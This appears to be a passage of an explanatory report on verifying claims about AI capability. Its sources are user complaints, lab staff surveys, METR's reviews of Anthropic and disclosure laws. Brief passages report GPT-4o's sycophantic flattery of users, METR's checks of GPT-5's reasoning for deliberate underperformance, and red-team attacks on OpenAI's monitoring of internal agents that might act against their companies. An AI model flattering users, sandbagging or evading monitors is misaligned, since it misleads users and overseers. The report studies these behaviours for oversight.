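Heavy users are likely to encounter rare faults because they send so many requests. If a bug affects 1% of requests at random, someone who sends 5 requests a week has about a 5% chance of encountering it that week, while someone who sends 300 has about a 95% chance. But models also make ordinary mistakes, so the heavy user still has to recognise that something unusual is happening.

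In August and early September 2025, many Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three bugs Anthropic eventually found. One sent requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another corrupted the output of several models for days. The third, in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

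Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its test scores held up. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that nobody had reported. Because the bugs affected different models at different times, one user could have serious problems for a week while another noticed nothing.

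A similar thing happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | It forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools |
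| A new instruction limited the text between uses of tools to 25 words | April 16 to April 20 | The quality of its code fell |

In this case customers had better evidence about the product than the people who built it. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code heavily, but neither their own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems at first. Some of them weren't using the public version, and two unrelated experiments made the March 26 bug harder to find. The company has promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

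The users were right that the product had got worse, but as Willison (2026) pointed out, the faults were in the software around the model, so anyone who blamed the model itself was mistaken. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. An outside evaluator who tested the models through the API would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed the complaints.

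The size of the decline is uncertain. One of Anthropic's evaluations showed that the 25-word limit caused a 3% drop. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The first figure covers only one of the three changes and the second comes from one firm's work, so neither measures the decline for a typical user.

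### Complaints that are harder to judge

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool Codex in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team attributed the complaints to gradual changes in the tool's behavior and several smaller problems.

The investigation missed at least one bug. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch says it had been in every affected release since October 1. He or she sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce the bug and measurements of its effect in January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. But this doesn't show that the bug caused most of the complaints.

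Complaints of this kind are also very common. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, describes a "honeymoon phase" after each new release, followed by a slow decline. Users could get this impression even if the model never changed. They give it harder tasks once it handles the easy ones, and early successes make later failures more disappointing.

If users complain after every release, whether or not anything is wrong, an outsider can learn very little from the number of complaints. A report that gives the date, the version and an example that fails every time is much better evidence. Anthropic said users helped it find the faults in Claude Code by sending such examples and by using its feedback command.

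### The GPT-4o testers

Hands-on testers inside a company can also notice something that its measurements miss. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version did well on the company's tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

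Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

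The testers had noticed a change in tone and style but hadn't worked out what was wrong, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have measured it. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust its tests over its testers, though that is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If most of the updates that worry them are fine, letting their unease block a release would also stop many good updates.

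### Abilities that users found first

Users have sometimes discovered that a model could do more than its developer had described. In the summer of 2020, people playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, noticed that the model did better at arithmetic if a character in the story explained each step, and some posted their results on the forum 4chan. Researchers had already trained models to write out their working, but the players got the improvement from an existing model just by changing the request.

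Researchers at Google published systematic tests of the technique in January 2022 and called it chain-of-thought prompting. That May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that adding only "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems raised one model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. OpenAI later trained o1 and its successors to reason this way by default.

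In September 2023, the programmer Grant Slatton found that an OpenAI model called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess about as well as a good club player, although ChatGPT was known for playing badly. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher then tested the model against chess programs. He estimated its rating at about 1,750, but it attempted an illegal move in 16% of games.

Users make such discoveries because millions of them try things no test designer thought of. For the same reason, they also pass on many tricks that don't work. One popular tip was to offer the model money or threaten it. In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tried this on two sets of difficult exam questions and found it generally made no significant difference. A user who tries a trick once and gets a better answer can't tell whether the trick helped, because the model might have given the better answer anyway.

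### Guessing what else a model can do

Nobody can try a model on everything, so users must generalise from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this. Participants in an online survey first estimated how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 kinds of test.

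For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. They were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. When they did generalise, they tended to expect of the model what they would expect of a person, which could mislead them. For example, Llama 2 correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of who was playing where in a football match, then got an almost identical puzzle wrong.

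Because of such gaps, a more capable model can do worse in practice. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user might correctly use the first model only for arithmetic, but trust the second with all three subjects. If the user divides their questions to the second model equally among those subjects, it answers only two-thirds of them correctly, while the first model is always right.

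To test real models this way, the researchers trained a small language model to predict people's estimates from the survey. They then scored the predicted estimates against eight models' actual answers, with this formula for each question:

Score = y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability people would give that the model answers correctly, and α sets how much wrong answers count. The researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. An α of 1 suits someone who will use a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, such as a doctor asking about a dose.

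At the 50% setting, GPT-4 did best of the eight, with 0.569. At the 99% setting it did worst, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, did best, with only a slightly higher score of 0.392. Almost all the weight at the 99% setting falls on wrong answers, so these scores mean that people were badly overconfident about both models. They would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%.

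The participants saw one answer at a time from a model they couldn't become familiar with, whereas a heavy user sees thousands of answers from the same model. Vafa and colleagues accept that people's expectations may change as they learn more about AI. Familiarity should help most with tasks the user does every day, and much less with tasks they have never tried.

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux later found, in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), that people assume the same tasks are hard for AI as for humans, which may explain these errors. People therefore conclude too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. For example, a user may underrate a model's mathematics after seeing it miscount the letters in a word, or trust it to count after seeing it prove a theorem.

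### Judging one's own work, and enjoying praise

Knowing about AI doesn't necessarily help people judge how well they have done with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. They scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance. A second study, with 452 people, gave similar results.

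This seems to conflict with the study of AI-written articles, where people who hardly used AI were overconfident, but the tasks were different. People who read AI text every day learn its vocabulary and can spot it in an article. A wrong answer to a logic problem can look just like a right one, and nobody told the participants which answers were wrong. The logic study also measured knowledge, not hours of use, so it doesn't show that heavy use itself makes people overconfident. The programmers in METR's first trial made a similar mistake about time, thinking AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

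People also like answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less inclined to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

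OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Users in the A/B test may have liked the new version for the same agreeableness that made it a bad release. A high user rating is therefore weak evidence that a model is more capable, particularly when the user can't check its answers.

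### Most people don't use the best models

Someone who uses AI 40 hours a week can still know little about the frontier if they use a free or older model. Nolan reports that in April 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. Even if every subscriber used it every week, they would be only about 6% of weekly users.

Paying users don't always choose the strongest model either. In August 2025, Sam Altman reported that before the release of GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and only 7% of those on the $20 Plus plan used a reasoning model on a given day. Most Plus subscribers therefore rarely or never used the reasoning models they were paying for. GPT-5 could switch to longer reasoning automatically, and within days of its release, Altman said, the figures had risen to 7% and 24%.

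Programmers are more likely to see what the best models can do. In Anthropic's data from 2026, 54% of Claude Code sessions used Opus, then the company's most capable widely available class of model, compared with only 10% of sessions in its chat and office products. A programmer and a teacher could both say they use Claude every day but be describing models of very different strength.

These differences can mislead in either direction. A free user whose model invents a reference may decide that AI can't be trusted with research, when a stronger model would have looked the reference up. Someone who always runs the strongest model at its highest setting may decide that AI has already transformed office work, when most offices use something weaker. Impressions can also be out of date. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 may still repeat the failures they saw then.

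### Matt Shumer's essay

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. In February 2026 he posted an essay called *Something Big Is Happening*, comparing the moment to the weeks before Covid-19 shut down much of the world. Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* reports that it had over 70 million views. Fortune published a shorter version as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026).

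Shumer's evidence came mainly from his own work. He wrote that he would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product with "no corrections needed". The AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app and clicked through it to find problems. Shumer is a credible witness here because he knew what he had asked for and could see whether he got it.

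His experience was better than average, though. In Anthropic's Claude Code data, which covers the same months, people in software jobs reached a verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, and at least a partial success in 89%. Many successful sessions leave no proof that they worked, so the true rate of full success is probably between those figures.

An app can also have serious faults that its owner won't find by clicking through it. Nolan reports tests by Veracode, a company that sells code security tools, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of programming tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1, released eight months earlier. Shumer had told readers that if AI "even kind of works" at something today, it would almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. Opus hadn't improved on this measure, although OpenAI's models did better, at around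 30%.

Shumer warned readers not to judge AI by its free versions, which he said were "over a year behind" the paid ones. The warning was sound, but the figure was too high. ChatGPT's free users had been able to use GPT-5 since August 2025, and Claude's free users could use Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both groups faced tight usage limits, so the gap between what free and paid users actually used was probably larger than the gap in release dates.

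His weakest claims concerned other people's jobs. He expected workers in law, finance, medicine and other fields to go through what programmers had just been through, and said that nothing done on a computer was safe in the medium term. For law, he relied on partners at large firms who had contacted him because the latest models impressed them. Lawyers who had tried the same models and found them useless had no reason to write to him. He also mentioned a lawyer friend who kept finding reasons why AI wouldn't work at his firm, but left out the reasons.

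Critics mostly accepted what Shumer said about the technology but objected to what he concluded from it. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Pavón argued that regulation, purchasing rules, legal liability and the inertia of large organisations would affect how fast AI spread. The newsletter article *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* also said Shumer had some facts right but had jumped to questionable conclusions.

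Shumer had a commercial interest in the subject, and the essay invited readers to follow his account for advice on which model to use. Earlier, in September 2024, he had announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. Outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores, and he apologised for getting ahead of himself.

Shumer was right, however, that AI progress hadn't stalled, as mathematical results later that year showed. He gave only three explanations for disagreement: people hadn't used current models, had a reason to play AI down, or were remembering the models of 2024. None of these would apply to a lawyer who had used the best model every day for months and seen no improvement in its legal work, and that lawyer would know more than Shumer about whether AI was ready to practise law.

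## How far can outsiders verify what lab staff report?

For its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could take over AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's own tests of autonomous work, so these no longer helped much, and Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even if the company made modest improvements to the software around it.

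METR could check this claim because Anthropic showed it the survey questions and gave it details about the replies. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that five of the 16 respondents first gave an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection.

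However, one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't say. Nobody could have discovered this from the public report.

### Problems with the survey

The lowest available answer was "under 50%". Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who thought it was 0.1%, so the survey couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

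METR also doubted that staff could judge the question well, since the programmers in its trial had misjudged how AI affected their work. It was especially sceptical when people who hadn't spent much time using a model estimated what it could do with the best elicitation.

The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title included "ASL 4", a level at which Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The most important question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems.

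METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a direct message than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which showed no sign of strong pressure. Even without pressure, selective follow-up can bias a result. Anthropic went back only to people who had given worrying answers, so it could correct their misunderstandings but not those of people who had misread the question and answered "unlikely".

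### Why METR still agreed

METR found a gap in the argument as well as in the survey. Anthropic had treated the risk as low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. But progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted that the risk was very low because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

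Outsiders get that second kind of evidence only after a release. By the time METR published its review on May 8, Anthropic had already announced the much stronger Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Staff opinion therefore matters most for the models where outsiders have the hardest time checking it.

### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to the company, AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but sounded less sure of that rating, because the model had saturated the company's best tests.

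The private version, which METR read, was more uncertain about the speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

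The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But readers couldn't tell from it whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97, and they couldn't know that its own authors thought the real figure might be above two.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, uses a twofold speedup as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic later told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the company had already crossed the threshold.

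METR gave its formal verdict on November 5, almost twelve weeks after the public report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reached that conclusion during the most thorough outside study of a lab's research so far. The study ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

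Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one wouldn't have surprised them. AP (2026) began its report by saying that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

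The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made different analytical choices, and its estimate was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Its two possible explanations for the 1.4 estimate are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

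Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He points out that someone with only the public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the pace. The unreleased models make that reading much less plausible.

Researchers with only public data had also found an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI had released the first of those models in September 2024, well inside the period METR used as its baseline, so this may not be the same acceleration.

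METR also tried to work out why progress had sped up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. This guess is much less certain than the estimate of the pace. Other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each would have taken a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

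Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind these conclusions because of Anthropic's redactions. METR had the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted material, and did, but readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive.

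METR didn't have complete access either. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance. It had access to scores, records and the people who could explain them, but it couldn't have noticed for itself if an internal model did badly on work that Anthropic hadn't measured.

Still, the assessment is much better evidence than a statement from the company. METR controlled the method and the conclusions, and took no payment from Anthropic, though it did receive free tokens. According to Mowshowitz, people at METR had also expected less acceleration, so they are less likely to have found it only because they were looking for it.

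### Why faster coding doesn't mean equally fast research

Lab staff usually describe AI's effect on their own work, not on the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Even if AI really made coding eight times faster, research would speed up by less, because researchers also think, read, talk and wait for experiments. If they keep doing the same mix of work, the total gain is:

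Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI speeds up, measured before AI, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week coding. With AI, the 20 hours of coding take 2.5 hours, and the other 20 hours of work still take 20. The week's work now takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

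In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The same formula implies that, for this to be true of a fixed set of tasks, AI would have to speed up at least 92% of the work, even if it did that part instantly. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

But the code figures show that researchers have changed their mix of work. If the mix had stayed the same, the amount of code they wrote could also have grown only 1.8 times, not eight. They must be writing more code for every hour of other work, perhaps because they now run checks and build tools that used to take too long.

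Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allows for this with a standard economic formula in which code and other work can partly replace each other:

Researcher speedup = M^β

M is how many times more code people produce, and β is the share of time they spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, the speedup is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that the speedup hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the speedup falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

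All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first developer trial, people wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and the estimated speedup falls to around 2. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects that much of the new code is also nearly worthless, and that staff write only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula would then give a speedup of about 1.6. Outsiders can't settle much of this disagreement, but Anthropic could do so with data it already has.

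Faster researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, so the company's overall progress speeds up less than they do. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which researchers would have to be 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra thinks the figure may by now be about ten. She reasons that progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so if compute grows at the same rate as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which means squaring that figure, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as fast. Her estimate is higher still because new improvements get harder to find.

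Cotra notes that this figure is close to the 12 that staff reported in the Slack polls. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because Greenblatt's formula links the same doubling of progress to a speedup of 3.5. Until researchers know how labour and computing combine, outsiders can't use one figure to check the other.

Companies could make their staff surveys easier to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to an earlier survey in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. It asks Anthropic to state precisely what its leaders believe, and suggests that a third party survey or interview the employees. Publishing only an average can also hide how much the answers vary. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a summary of a system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of twofold but a mean of more than threefold,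 so a few very high answers must have pulled up the mean.

### Who decides what a reviewer can publish

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review of the February report. It did neither, even though METR concluded that the company's evidence was inadequate. A veto would have been hard to hide, because METR had permission throughout to tell the public that it was reviewing the report. Without that permission, outsiders would see only the reviews a company had allowed and couldn't tell how many critical ones it had blocked.

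Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the same conditions in October on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal August report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six people from METR received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Evaluators with this kind of access can check a claim against internal records without asking for each document.

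METR still depends on AI companies for access and tokens, as it acknowledges. Money is less of a concern, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But a company that disliked an assessment could offer less access for the next one. Companies also have a legitimate reason to be cautious. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, although METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

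### Reviews of OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has allowed several outside reviews, but none has covered how much AI speeds up its research. METR assessed GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI answered a written "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. METR also used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. On LessWrong, METR's Sato listed what the published report left out, including details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of it had affected the conclusions.

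An evaluator can collect information through a checklist with little effort, and a company takes a bigger risk by lying to the evaluator in writing than by staying silent. But the evaluator can't confirm most of the answers. METR later assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before their releases. In October 2026, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The two found several new weaknesses, which is direct evidence that staff had overlooked something.

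Google has taken part in one comparable exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in letting METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against them. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models and could read the models' reasoning. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

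| Review | What METR examined | Company's control over publication | Effect of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 report, section on automated research | The report, survey questions and other private material | Could redact or veto | None made |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and private evidence | Chose which private evidence METR could disclose | Not important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
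| Anthropic's August 2026 report, section on misalignment | The internal report only | Could redact or veto | None made |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal scores, training data and interviews | Could redact | Removed most of the best evidence |

METR's deepest study of one company also had the most important redactions. A company has little to redact from a review based on one report, but an evaluator who studies its training methods will inevitably learn trade secrets. Outsiders may therefore have to choose between a shallow review they can check and a deeper one they have to take on trust.

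METR's list of publications up to November 5, 2026 contains no review of Google alone and no assessment of research speed at any company except Anthropic. When staff at OpenAI or Google say AI has doubled their pace of research, no outsider has checked the claim the way METR checked Anthropic's.

### Published measurements and government tests

Companies can also publish regular measurements rather than occasional statements, as Anthropic did for three internal models in December 2026. These records make it harder for a company to change its account later. If Anthropic releases one of those models, outsiders can test it and see whether its score was about right. But companies run the tests themselves and choose which models to include, and outsiders can't check the scores of models that are never released.

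Government testers can examine a model before its release without sharing their results with competitors. The US government's testing institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let it test their models this way. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview while only selected organisations could use it, and AISI's results gave the public much better evidence than Anthropic's announcement had.

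These tests show what one version of a model can do under particular conditions. They can't confirm that staff work faster with it, because that depends on how a company organises its research. The model may also change after testing, as happened with Mythos Preview. A test before release comes too late to check claims about a model the company has used internally for months.

### Disclosure laws

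California's SB 53 bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Large developers must publish their safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This gives the public a little of what METR negotiated with Anthropic, but no one like METR to tell them whether the missing parts matter.

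The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A ban on misleading statements is also hard to apply to cases like the August report. Anthropic could argue that "not yet by a factor of 2" was its honest best estimate, and the regulator would need the private version to argue otherwise.

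The law may also miss some important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, but McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability as their methods improve, so a fixed limit covers fewer models each year unless lawmakers update it.

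New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Outsiders can learn from an incident report that a model did something its developer hadn't expected, but not whether staff are right about abilities that haven't yet caused trouble.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models before putting it on the European market, and usually to have outside evaluators test the model. The public sees at most a summary of the report. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Since the deadline depends on the European release, a company can use a model internally for a long time before the report is due.

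### Outside auditors

Anthropic and other companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, so auditors may start work before they know what to check.

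Cotra (2026) had already argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can compare a company's reported revenue with its contracts and bank records, following rules that say when a sale counts. No such rules exist for a statement that AI has made research "significantly faster". An auditor could confirm that Anthropic surveyed 16 people and added up the answers correctly, and still miss almost everything METR objected to.

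Auditors' independence will matter as much as their method. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it examines. One of the evaluators Anthropic has chosen is the consulting firm Accenture, but the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Claude-based services to businesses. A firm that earns money from Claude's success has a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic, even if it owns no shares.

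Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then read METR's full assessment without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, as long as nobody leaked it.

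### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal problems that a company has kept from its auditors. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety posed by a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal way to raise such concerns. These provisions meet some of the requests that current and former lab staff made in the 2024 open letter.

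The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It may not cover a pretraining engineer who thinks a company has understated a model's abilities, or someone who thinks the company has exaggerated them, since exaggeration usually doesn't endanger public safety.

Staff at a listed company can also use American securities law, which protects employees who report that their company has misled investors. This has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November. Exaggerated claims about a model could count as misleading if they were important enough to affect the share price. A vague forecast by an executive probably wouldn't, because the law gives companies considerable leeway for predictions that turn out to be wrong.

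Investigators would still have to check what a whistleblower told them. They could compare test results or an internal memo with other records, but if an employee reported only an impression that the next model is frighteningly good, they would have the same problem METR had with Anthropic's survey.

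## How should policymakers weigh testimony from each group?

Lawmakers often have to judge claims about AI before anyone has checked them. A senator can't test an unreleased model, and a thorough outside review takes months. If a lab employee, a hospital doctor and an enthusiastic user disagree about what AI can do, the senator, who knows less than any of them, has to decide whom to believe.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/expert problem. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts without becoming one:

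- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well they answer their rivals
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Applying Goldman's list to AI witnesses

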